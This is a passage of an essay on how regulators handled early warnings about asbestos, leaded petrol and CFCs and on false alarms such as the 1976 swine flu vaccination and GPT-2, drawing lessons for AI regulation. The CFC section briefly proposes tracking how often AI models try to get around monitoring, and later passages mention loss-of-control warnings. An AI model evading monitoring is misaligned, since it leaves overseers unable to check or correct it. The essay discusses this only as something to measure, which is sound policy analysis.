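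British officials were waiting for medical proof, but they did little to obtain it. An inquiry in 1917 took no action because "no further evidence incriminating asbestos had come to light". By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. The insurers had no better statistics than the British inspectors, but they had a financial reason to be cautious, because paying a dying worker's claim would cost them more than losing a healthy worker's premium.

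The medical evidence against asbestos began to build up in 1924, when a pathologist wrote up the death of Nellie Kershaw, who had worked in a spinning room in Rochdale. After a case in a Glasgow hospital in 1928, the Factory Inspectorate had Edward Merewether, one of its doctors, examine 363 asbestos workers. A quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The rate was 66 percent among those with at least 20 years in the industry and zero among those with less than four. These figures were probably too low, because Merewether saw only people still well enough to work. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules in 1931, within four years of the start of his inquiry.

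The 1931 rules dealt with the harm that Merewether had counted. Spinners seemed to get asbestosis rarely, so officials and manufacturers agreed that any process no dustier than ordinary spinning needed no special controls. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules applied to factories, but people who installed asbestos were often in more danger than those who made it. In 1964 the American doctor Irving Selikoff reported asbestosis in 339 of 392 people, including insulation workers, who had at least 20 years of exposure. He used a trade union's records because a manufacturer had refused to show him its own.

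Asbestos also causes cancer, which takes longer to appear. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that Rochdale workers with at least 20 years' exposure had ten times the expected rate of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa traced 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, and found that all but two of the patients had been in contact with asbestos. Some had played on mine waste as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and the disease appeared about 40 years later on average. Merewether could not have accounted for mesothelioma in a dust limit in 1930.

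Britain's ban on all asbestos took effect in 1999, and other EU countries had until 2005 to introduce one. A 1999 forecast put future deaths in the EU at 250,000 to 400,000 over about 35 years. A Dutch study for Greenpeace calculated that a ban in 1965, when most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims compared with the actual ban in 1993. The Dutch government expected 52,600 victims in all between 1969 and 2030, so the 28-year delay may account for nearly two-thirds of them.

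Gee and Greenberg attribute part of the delay to a "latency lacuna". Factories gradually became cleaner, so whenever a study found disease, a manufacturer could truthfully reply that the sick workers had been exposed to the higher dust levels of twenty years earlier. Nobody could prove that current levels were dangerous without waiting another twenty years. Gee and Greenberg also describe a "pensioners' party fallacy". When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers pointed to the healthy retired colleagues who came to the annual party, overlooking those who had died.

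### Was the warning clear at the time?

Bartrip (1998), in *Too little, too late?*, argues that historians have judged British officials with too much hindsight. Early references to asbestos were few and short. Asbestos filled less than six lines of the 536-page factory report for 1899, and an 891-page book on dangerous trades from 1902 mentioned it once. The industry employed only 3,762 people in 1921. Asbestosis came on slowly and looked like tuberculosis, and workers who fell ill left the factories, so inspectors no longer saw them. Other materials appeared to be killing more people. Bartrip finds no one who accused the inspectorate of delay at the time, and Thomas Legge, its former chief doctor, praised its speed after 1924.

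Officials had a good defence for not regulating asbestos in 1906, but they could have held an inquiry. A reader of those reports at the time would have had no strong reason to single out asbestos from the other hazards, and strict rules for every dusty trade would have been expensive. Checking whether nine people from one room had died, however, would not have required hindsight. The industry's small size made it easy to overlook, but also cheap to survey, as Merewether showed with 363 workers. Deane had written that only comparative death statistics would be convincing, although she thought them practically unattainable for a single factory with the time and opportunity then available. Legge later wrote that opportunities for discovery and prevention "were badly missed".

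Bartrip's defence of the 1931 rules is less convincing. Inspectors recorded 18 asbestos deaths in 1957, twice as many as in 1931, while imports had risen by more than 600 percent. Bartrip concludes that deaths fell relative to the size of the industry. But people who died in 1957 had mostly breathed the dust decades earlier, when the industry was much smaller. Dividing deaths by the same year's imports would make almost any slow disease in a growing industry appear to decline. The rules may still have helped, as Doll thought, but this ratio isn't evidence that they did.

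Classifying asbestos by counted harm would have worked reasonably well for asbestosis if someone had counted cases earlier, but not for mesothelioma, because the first cases appeared decades after exposure.

Companion chatbots resemble asbestos in some ways. If they harm people, the harm may build up over months and look like an illness with other causes. Harmed users may also stop using the product, so a survey of current users could miss them and repeat the mistake of the pensioners' party. The latency lacuna could be even harder to close, because a developer that replaces its model every few months can object that nearly any study describes an old version. However, the reported chatbot harms have taken months or a few years to appear, rather than forty years. Conversations also leave a written record, whereas nobody knows how much dust Nellie Kershaw breathed. But the developer holds that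 record, and outside researchers may have as much trouble getting it as Selikoff had with the manufacturer's files.

### Leaded fuel: a small harm to almost everyone

In 1921 chemists at General Motors found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923. People had known since Roman times that lead damages the mind, and in 1922 the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the company about the risk. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* quotes the reply from Thomas Midgley, who had led the research. He wrote that the company had considered the question seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably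 have too little lead to detect.

The first deaths from leaded fuel were among the factory workers who made it. In October 1924 five workers at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey died within days of one another, and another 35 developed severe neurological symptoms. At least six more died at two other plants. Workers at the one in Deepwater, New Jersey, called it "the house of butterflies" because so many of them hallucinated insects. The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington for 20 May.

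A month before the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had warned safety engineers of a slower kind of harm. In a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He had earlier refused to study the compound for General Motors, and he objected to the company paying for the government's animal tests. Ethyl, which made the additive, had the right to approve drafts of the test reports before publication.

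Everyone at the conference agreed that the factory deaths had to stop. The industry's representatives blamed them on careless handling, which they thought better discipline would solve. The dispute was about exhaust fumes in the street, for which nobody had good data. Robert Kehoe, a doctor who consulted for Ethyl, promised that the company would stop distribution immediately if anyone showed "an actual hazard" to the public. But he said that nobody should discard so useful a material "on the basis of opinion". A hospital doctor named Touart argued for the opposite rule, under which leaded petrol would stay off the market until somebody had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous.

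*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) points out a weakness in Kehoe's position, although it sounds like ordinary respect for evidence. Sales would continue while the evidence was gathered. Ethyl would have been right if leaded petrol turned out to be harmless, but if it was harmful, proof would take many years and the public would bear the damage until then. Touart's rule has the opposite weakness. A regulator who applied it literally would approve hardly anything, because nobody can prove conclusively that a product has no harmful effect at all.

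The Surgeon General opened the conference by explaining that no federal law gave his service authority over products like leaded petrol, even if they proved harmful. Some of the delay that followed was due to this lack of legal power, which better evidence would not have fixed.

### How "no evidence of harm" became "evidence of no harm"

After the conference, a committee of scientists had about seven months to study 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. It reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded petrol, provided proper regulations controlled its use. It also warned that wider or longer use might reveal chronic disease, and urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating.

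Even if all 252 people had been exposed and none had fallen ill, the study could only have ruled out illness rates above about 1.2 percent over its duration, by the rule of three. In a country of about 115 million people, a rate just below that would mean more than a million cases. The study would also have missed a poison that takes ten years to cause harm.

A study that finds no harm is stronger evidence of safety if it had a better chance of detecting harm. Suppose someone thinks leaded petrol is equally likely to be harmful or safe. If a study with a 90 percent chance of detecting the harm finds none, the probability of harm falls to about 9 percent. If the study had only a 10 percent chance, the probability falls only to about 47 percent, so the result is almost no evidence of safety.

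This distinction soon disappeared from public discussion. Newspapers reported that the committee had found leaded petrol safe. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research and accepted Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay, since there was no sign of immediate danger. For about 40 years all studies of the additive depended on industry money, and Kehoe directed most of the work from a laboratory that the additive's makers had built for him. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticizing leaded petrol on the grounds that it was "entirely safe", a claim the committee had never made.

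Kehoe's studies also hid the harm because lead pollution was already so widespread that he had no clean group for comparison. He compared workers who handled the additive with others at the same plant, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was natural and therefore harmless at ordinary levels. When critics objected that the second group had also breathed lead, he went to a farming village outside Mexico City and found lead there too, in the people, their food and their utensils.

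Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had measured the age of the Earth, discovered the mistake because lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he used geochemical estimates of natural lead to argue that Americans carried at least 100 times the natural amount in their bodies. Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended publication so that others could demolish it. Patterson later lost research contracts, but Congress held hearings on lead the following year, and public money for independent research came in the early 1970s.

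The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first health-based limit on lead in petrol in December 1973. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), two of the officials who drafted it, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* how much the decision owed to independent scientists. The industry sued and eventually lost. In 1976 an appeals court held that under the Clean Air Act regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". Another reason for the change was that lead ruins catalytic converters, which General Motors had announced in 1970 it would fit to its new cars.

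The United States had almost finished removing lead from petrol by 1987, and Europe took until about 2005. The delay after Henderson's prediction was 50 to 70 years in most rich countries. Americans burned more than 6 million tons of lead in petrol between 1926 and 1985.

The harm lead did to most people was too small for a doctor to notice. In 1979 Herbert Needleman measured lead in children's milk teeth and found that children with higher levels scored about five points lower on intelligence tests, on average. A loss that small is hard to see in one child, but its effect on a population is large. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If the whole curve shifts down by five points, the share of children below 70 rises from 2.3 to 4.8 percent, and the share above 130 falls from 2.3 to 1.0 percent. Lead also raises the risk of heart disease and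 stroke, and *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) attributes millions of early deaths to leaded petrol.

Acting earlier would have cost money, though probably less than the industry claimed. In 1921 Midgley drove a test car on petrol with 30 percent alcohol and praised how cleanly it burned. He also estimated that making enough alcohol for the whole country from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon. By 1925 Ethyl's backers were denying that any alternative to lead existed. US navy tests in 1933 found a 20 percent alcohol blend almost exactly equal to leaded petrol, but nobody published the results.

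Counted harm led to leaded petrol being treated as dangerous in 1925, but only inside the factories. A system based on counted harm would have kept it in the lowest risk class for the public for another half a century. Measuring exposure would have worked much better than counting victims. The average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, as refiners halved their use of lead, so blood tests could have revealed the earlier rise in exposure decades sooner, before anyone knew exactly what the lead was doing.

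An AI product that slightly weakened people's skills or slightly shifted their opinions would present the same problem. Databases would have no incidents to record, and once nearly everybody used the product there would be no unexposed group for comparison. Researchers who want to detect such effects need measurements from before a product spreads. They have an advantage over Patterson because outsiders can test many AI models without the developer's approval. But lead was a known poison in 1925, whereas it isn't clear that small effects of this kind from AI would be harmful, or even that they exist.

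### CFCs: a prediction from chemistry

Midgley also led the team that introduced CFCs as refrigerants around 1930. Early household refrigerators used gases such as sulphur dioxide and ammonia, which could poison a family if they leaked. CFCs did not burn and had very low toxicity. Judged by observed harm, they were a major safety improvement, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foam and cleaning solvents.

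Concern about the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, began with aircraft. In *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) describe warnings in 1970 and 1971 that exhaust from a planned fleet of supersonic airliners would destroy ozone. They say these warnings helped to end American plans for the fleet, though noise and cost were also major objections when Congress cut off the money in 1971. The alarm was still useful because it led the government to pay for a large research programme on the upper atmosphere, which reported in 1975 that chlorine from CFCs would destroy ozone six times as efficiently as the nitrogen oxides from aircraft.

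In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues reported that nearly all the CFCs of the two main types that anyone had ever made were still in the air. As McLinden and Huber (2020), in *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*, recall, Lovelock's team wanted to use the gases to trace air movements and wrote that they presented "no conceivable hazard". A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland asked where such stable gases would eventually go. They concluded that CFCs would drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom could then destroy ozone in a cycle:

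Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the cycle and destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone or identified a victim. Molina and Rowland estimated that a 10 percent loss could cause 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States alone, and they called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans.

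CFC producers paid for newspaper advertisements that questioned the science, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. But some manufacturers, beginning with SC Johnson, switched to other propellants and advertised the fact. By 1978, when the United States banned non-essential CFC aerosols, almost every American company had switched, helped by the fact that the alternatives were cheaper. Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands also introduced bans, but most of Europe did not, and refrigeration and other uses of CFCs continued everywhere.

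The forecasts then became less alarming. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued production at 1977 levels would eventually reduce global ozone by 5 to 7 percent, and public interest faded. In 1981 British and Japanese stations in Antarctica had begun to record springtime losses of about 20 percent, but the scientists did not publish the readings that year or compare them with other stations' readings. A Japanese team reported the loss in 1984 without recognizing its importance. In May 1985 the British team published its measurements and blamed CFCs, although it had not yet proved the cause.

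The theory correctly identified CFCs as the cause of ozone loss but badly underestimated the damage in Antarctica. For several years, the forecasting models made a serious problem look moderate because they left out reactions on the surfaces of icy polar clouds. These reactions turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone very quickly in spring. Susan Solomon and others worked out the role of these reactions in 1986.

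In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50 percent cut in the main CFCs. Later amendments ended production altogether. The protocol worked largely because its first signatories included almost all the main producing countries and because it restricted trade with countries outside it. By 2017 the world had phased out 99 percent of the controlled substances.

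### What earlier action on CFCs would have changed

Atmospheric models give some idea of what the Montreal Protocol prevented. Chipperfield, Dhomse and colleagues (2015), in *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, calculated that without it a deep ozone hole would already have opened over the Arctic. According to *Success of Montreal Protocol Demonstrated by Comparing High-Quality UV Measurements* (2019), ultraviolet light would have more than doubled in strength at some latitudes by mid-century without the treaty.

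Mégie (2006) concluded that if governments had taken strict precautions sooner, they could have prevented the problem, or eased it faster, at a fairly modest extra cost. Any such estimate has to assume that industry would have found substitutes as quickly under earlier pressure. That assumption has some support, since one manufacturer had identified two possible replacements by 1977, and both later went into wide use. In 1987 an international team of experts estimated that the new chemicals would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs, which sold for less than two dollars a kilogram. Recovering and recycling old CFCs was cheaper than producing the new chemicals.

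Governments might also have had evidence much sooner. *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) used 16 simulations of the atmosphere from 1950 to estimate when modern satellites could have distinguished human damage from natural variation. The estimate was about 1957, or 1963 with the effect of the sun's eleven-year cycle left in. The main cause of the damage in those years was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent. The loss would have been detectable first in the upper stratosphere over the tropics, where natural variation is very small, although ozone fell faster elsewhere. It would not have been detectable in the total amount of ozone overhead, which ground stations measured at the time.

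Nobody had such instruments in 1957, but the case suggests that a monitoring programme should look where normal variation is smallest, which may not be where the damage is worst. For AI, that might mean watching a few narrow, stable measures, such as how often models try to get around monitoring in a fixed set of tasks, as well as looking for large incidents.

Classifying risks by counted harm would have failed for CFCs. Even in 1987, the negotiators of the Montreal Protocol could not have named one person whose skin cancer was caused by CFCs. They acted on the theory that CFCs deplete ozone, measurements of ozone, and a physical link between ultraviolet light and disease.

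The more serious AI warnings, about weapons and loss of control, resemble the CFC warnings because they also start from a mechanism. In both cases, the harm could cross borders, and a small number of companies make the most capable products. The separate Antarctic readings are also a warning for AI developers, since each may hold a few odd results that would look significant only beside its competitors' results.

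AI differs greatly from CFCs, however. Chemists could measure each reaction in a laboratory and calculate roughly how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for loss of control of AI. CFC molecules also behave the same way every year, while AI models keep gaining abilities. And manufacturers could replace a propellant without losing much, but a company that gives up a powerful general-purpose model has no obvious substitute.

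### What separates the three cases

| Hazard | First warning | First lasting national rule | Full ban or phase-out | What led to the first rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931, after 33 years | 1999, after 101 years | A medical survey of workers |
| Leaded petrol (United States) | 1922 | 1973, after 51 years | 1987, after 65 years | The Clean Air Act and independent research |
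| CFCs (United States, then worldwide) | 1974 | 1978, after 4 years | 1990 treaty amendment, after 16 years | A prediction and a consumer boycott |

CFCs were regulated fastest even though they had no victims to count, but this doesn't show that regulators find theory more persuasive than deaths. Hair spray was easy to reformulate, and the political conditions were different. American rules on lead and CFCs both date from the 1970s, after Congress had passed new environmental laws and President Nixon had set up the EPA to enforce them. The warning about lead was half a century older than the one about CFCs, but in 1925 the Surgeon General had no such law to use. Having an agency with the power to act may have mattered more than the kind of evidence.

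Bartrip's objection about hindsight also applies to the three cases to different degrees. It is entirely right about CFCs before 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* acknowledge that some of the costly consequences in its case histories could not have been foreseen. The objection is partly right about asbestos, where the early signs were real but faint. It is weakest for leaded petrol, because Henderson and several other leading scientists stated the danger publicly at the time, officials heard them, and the government's committee asked for studies that nobody carried out.

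Waiting also does more damage when harm continues after a ban. Lead in people's blood fell within a few years of the cuts to leaded fuel. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the 1990s and will not return to its 1980 level until around the middle of this century. In Britain, mesothelioma deaths were forecast to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did. AI products also differ in how easily a release can be reversed. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within hours, but once it has published a model's weights, copies remain on other people's computers. A regulator can therefore wait longer for evidence about a model on the company's servers than about one with published weights.

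## False alarms: rules that turned out to be unnecessary

Regulators also act against hazards that turn out not to exist, and opponents of new rules often claim that this happens all the time. While preparing its first collection of early warnings, the European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Two researchers later searched for such cases, and the agency published their results in its second collection.

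### Eighty-eight alleged cases

Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count a case as a regulatory false positive if authorities took measures to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence gave "high confidence" that the activity did not pose it. They borrow "high confidence" from a scale used in climate science, where it means 67 to 95 percent. Bans, labels and restrictions count as measures, but a decision to study something further does not.

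In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) collected 88 alleged cases of over-regulation by searching the literature and interviewing experts from academia, industry and campaign groups. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then national agencies, then journal articles. They found that only four cases met the definition of a false positive.

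| Category | Cases | Why it is or isn't a false positive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence shows a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People worried, but no authority acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics considered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
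| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | Both parts of the definition are met | Saccharin |

Many accusations of false alarm were wrong. Critics had listed global warming, the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and the destruction of the ozone layer by CFCs as overblown scares.

One of the four remaining cases dates from 1971, when the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected Southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease, to ruin the harvest for a second year. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather. In 1977 the United States required a cancer warning on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism doesn't appear to operate in humans, and the government dropped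 the warning in 2000. In 1968 the Food and Drug Administration withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The agency approved no new uses until the 1980s, although a World Health Organization review in 1981 found the food safe at moderate doses. The fourth case is the 1976 swine flu vaccination.

Two of the four cases, the corn and the vaccine, were government programmes rather than restrictions on products. The corn case also may not count as a false alarm, since the predicted disease did arrive but was milder than expected.

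### What happens if the open cases count differently

The risk analyst Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to measure false positives but argued that its criteria label many highly uncertain risks as "real". His examples were treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and treating children's assumed exposure to contaminated soil as evidence that feared dioxin risks were real. He wrote that such criteria can classify even a nonexistent risk as "real", which would explain why so few false positives turned up.

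Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The largest group, the 32 open cases, has the biggest effect on the result:

| Treatment of the 32 open cases | False positives | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None is a false positive | 4 of 88 | 4.5% |
| Leave them all out | 4 of 56 | 7% |
| Half are false positives | 20 of 88 | 23% |
| All are false positives | 36 of 88 | 41% |

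Real risks outnumber false positives by seven to one in the first row but are outnumbered 36 to 28 in the last. The last row is too pessimistic about regulators, because they did not act in every open case and some of the hazards were real. The 32 open cases include mad cow disease and its human form, which has killed more than 170 people in Britain. But if Cox is right, some of the 28 "real" risks were false positives too, so the share of false positives could be even higher than 41 percent.

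Silicone breast implants, another of the 32, show how hard it can be to decide whether an alarm was false. The FDA restricted them in 1992 over fears that they caused autoimmune disease. Large studies found no such link, and the agency let them back on general sale in 2006. Doctors later connected some textured implants to a rare lymphoma that nobody was worrying about in 1992, so the case is not a clear false positive.

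Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between". Their evidence supports this for *proven* false positives. Proof that something is harmless is rare, and they report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A count that requires such proof will be low even if regulators often overreact.

### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

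In late January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006) reports that blood tests showed it had spread among more than 200 recruits. The paper is partly a defence, because David Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control, which recommended the vaccination program. A new health secretary dismissed him soon after the program ended.

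Officials had good reasons for alarm. Nobody under 50 had antibodies, and a major epidemic had followed every previous new strain. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans, and in 1957 health workers had given only a quarter of the vaccine doses before the disease was everywhere. Manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized eggs and were about to slaughter their roosters, as they did every year, and could not then have restarted production for months. A government memo argued that the administration "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

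On 24 March President Ford announced that the government would offer the vaccine to the whole population of about 200 million, at a cost of $135 million. One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until swine flu reappeared, but Hansen and Tickner report that the advisory committee never properly discussed the idea. The programme also went ahead despite two discouraging studies they describe. English researchers infected six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms and none became seriously ill, and an American experiment on monkeys suggested that the disease was mild.

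Health workers vaccinated about 45 million people in ten weeks that autumn. Swine flu did not appear, but doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder that can cause paralysis, in people who had received the vaccine. By mid-December they had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal, and on 16 December the government stopped the programme.

*Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response* puts the death toll at 25, while US Deadly Events' *1976* puts it at 58. The 58 deaths are from all of the more than 1,100 Guillain-Barré cases counted nationwide, and only half of those patients had received the vaccine. A rough calculation supports 25 as an estimate of the deaths the vaccine caused. The risk was about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinated people, or 450 among 45 million, and about 5 percent of patients died, which gives 23 or 24 deaths. The government also faced over 4,100 lawsuits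 and paid $83 million in compensation.

Sencer and Millar still think it is better to err on the side of overreaction when lives are at stake, although they call the decision to start vaccinating "worthy of serious question and debate". Making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions, and all the deaths followed from the second. But stockpiling the vaccine would also have been risky, because at a rate of 45 million people in ten weeks, vaccinating 200 million would have taken about 44 weeks, far too long if the epidemic had already begun. Storing most of the doses and vaccinating only the people at highest risk might have been a sensible compromise.

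### Why unnecessary rules are hard to recognize

Officials knew within months that the 1976 vaccination had been unnecessary because the flu season passed without a swine flu epidemic. The other three confirmed cases could also be checked because farmers harvested the corn, saccharin stayed on sale so researchers could study the people who used it, and scientists fed irradiated food to animals in hundreds of experiments.

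A ban usually prevents this kind of check because it leaves little exposure to study. The United States banned cyclamates, another group of sweeteners, around 1970, and Americans have had little exposure to them since. Many other countries allow cyclamates, which provides some evidence, but Hansen and Tickner still list them as an open case, along with red dye number 2, banned in 1976. A needless ban is therefore less likely than a needless label to be counted as a false positive.

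When a precaution works, people may make the opposite mistake and conclude that the disaster was never going to happen. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, and engineers feared they would read the year 2000 as 1900 and fail. Estimates of worldwide spending to prevent this, known as the Y2K problem, run from $300 billion to $600 billion. Almost nothing serious happened on 1 January 2000, and planes flew and the power stayed on. There were some real failures, such as a hospital computer in Sheffield that got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them incorrect risk figures for Down's syndrome.

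Sceptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea prepared much less for the Y2K bug than the United States and had few problems either. The comparison is reasonable because those countries are the nearest thing to an untreated group. But they bought much of their software from the same suppliers, which had already fixed it, and some depended less on computers. Some of the American spending was probably wasted, but the comparison can't show how much.

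Security experts had nearly the same argument in autumn 2026 about PHP, a programming language behind some 70 percent of websites. A research team had used AI to turn old bugs into working attacks, and the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, spent months quietly getting fixes to the largest web hosts. News of the two flaws leaked on 20 October, a day before the public fix, along with advice to take websites down and wait (Deniz, 2026, *php2shell*). The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*).

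The feared wave of break-ins did not come. By 22 October there had been millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 27 October the US cybersecurity agency had confirmed real attacks. One security company had also withdrawn its claim that the flaws were behind a break-in at a European government body (Alspach, 2026, *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*). The most serious case so far came a day later, when suspected China-linked hackers used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and get into a network linked to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*).

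Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, doubts that the precautions explain the mild outcome. He argues that the owners of a huge number of neglected websites did nothing, and that attackers would have broken into those sites if the flaws had been easy to exploit. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, gives more credit to the early fixes for large hosts, but agrees that the bugs were hard to exploit and that luck played a part. Hunt's evidence has the same weakness as the example of Italy in 2000, because some of the neglected sites sit on servers that the host had already fixed, or behind filters that their owners never think about. He was also writing only six days after the public fix, when quiet break-ins could easily have gone unnoticed.

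On 3 December Irei was still asking whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. The flaws existed and attackers used them, so the episode was not a false positive under Hansen and Tickner's definition. The forecast of mass break-ins was wrong, at least for the first weeks, but nobody can say how many there would have been if everyone had left their sites running.

### GPT-2, the AI industry's best-known false alarm

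In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories, and released only a small version of it. The company feared people would use the full model for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

People who think AI companies exaggerate their products' dangers still cite GPT-2. It is a very weak model by current standards, and hardly anyone now thinks that releasing it at once would have done serious damage. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full-sized model, two graduate students published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. No wave of fake news followed, so withholding the original can't have been what kept the public safe after that. This is only a partial test, though,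 because fake news is hard to trace to a particular model.

In March 2025, OpenAI suggested that its caution over GPT-2 had been out of proportion. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, objected publicly. He accepted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but argued that nobody could have known this in 2019 and that it was sensible to release the model in steps while watching for problems. His defence is convincing partly because the delay did little harm, as researchers waited nine months for the full model and some used the time to study how to detect its output.

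The warning about GPT-2 was wrong, but later Russian influence campaigns showed that the kind of harm it described was real. Under Hansen and Tickner's definition, GPT-2 would be an unregulated alarm because no government acted.

### Costs that nobody records

Patients and doctors can often trace the harm from a bad drug that a regulator approved, but when a regulator delays a good drug, people die of the disease they already had, and their families never learn that a treatment was waiting. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, a beta blocker, for people who had survived a heart attack, expecting it to save as many as 10,000 lives a year. Critics pointed to British evidence from 1975 that a related drug, practolol, reduced deaths. At that rate, six years of delay would mean as many as 60,000 deaths.

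Practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. The large Norwegian trial that provided conclusive evidence for timolol came out in April 1981. If the delay is counted from then, it lasted seven months and led to about 6,000 deaths. The delay led to deaths whichever starting date is used, but the number depends on when the evidence became good enough. The FDA's caution also kept thalidomide, which injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide, off the American market in the early 1960s.

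Restricting nuclear power can do similar hidden harm. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately closed almost half of its reactors and burned more coal. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that the resulting air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. That figure comes from models, because individual deaths can't be traced to the closures, and a full comparison would also have to count any accidents the closures prevented. The role of fear is less clear in the United States. Critics say fear after Three Mile Island halted new reactors, but Hansen and Tickner point out that utilities had ordered only 11 between 1975 and 1978, before the accident, mainly because of rising costs and slower growth in demand for electricity.

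Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives may do less lasting damage than false negatives because over-regulation "can be quickly caught". Their swine flu case fits this claim, but the saccharin label lasted 23 years and the FDA's pause on irradiation lasted more than a decade. They argue that the pause did consumers little harm, since better hygiene could prevent the same food poisoning. They don't show that hygiene improved, though, and they acknowledge that complete estimates of the costs and benefits don't exist.

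### Two lists chosen by their endings

Comparing the number of known false negatives, such as asbestos, leaded fuel and CFCs, with the number of false alarms, such as saccharin and swine flu, shows almost nothing about how often warnings are right, because the cases were collected selectively. The first *Late lessons* volume covers false negatives, and most of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

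Suppose scientists raise 2,000 warnings about products over a century, and an editor wants to compile a book of a dozen correct warnings that regulators ignored with terrible results. The editor could easily find a dozen if 1,000 of the warnings were correct, and probably still could if only 50 were. The two books would look much the same, but a regulator who acted on every warning would be right half the time in the first case and one time in forty in the second.

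To estimate the real rate of false alarms, someone would have to list every serious warning from a given period before its outcome was known, record how regulators responded to each, and follow them all for decades. For chemicals this would be slow but possible, because old journals and agency files hold many forgotten warnings. For AI, the list could start with the safety thresholds that companies have said their models may have crossed.

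## Precaution: when to act without proof

Following up every warning for decades would show only how often warnings turn out to be right. A regulator would still have to decide how likely a hazard must be before a rule is justified. That depends on what the rule costs and how bad the harm could be, so evidence too weak for one rule may be ample for another.

### The break-even probability

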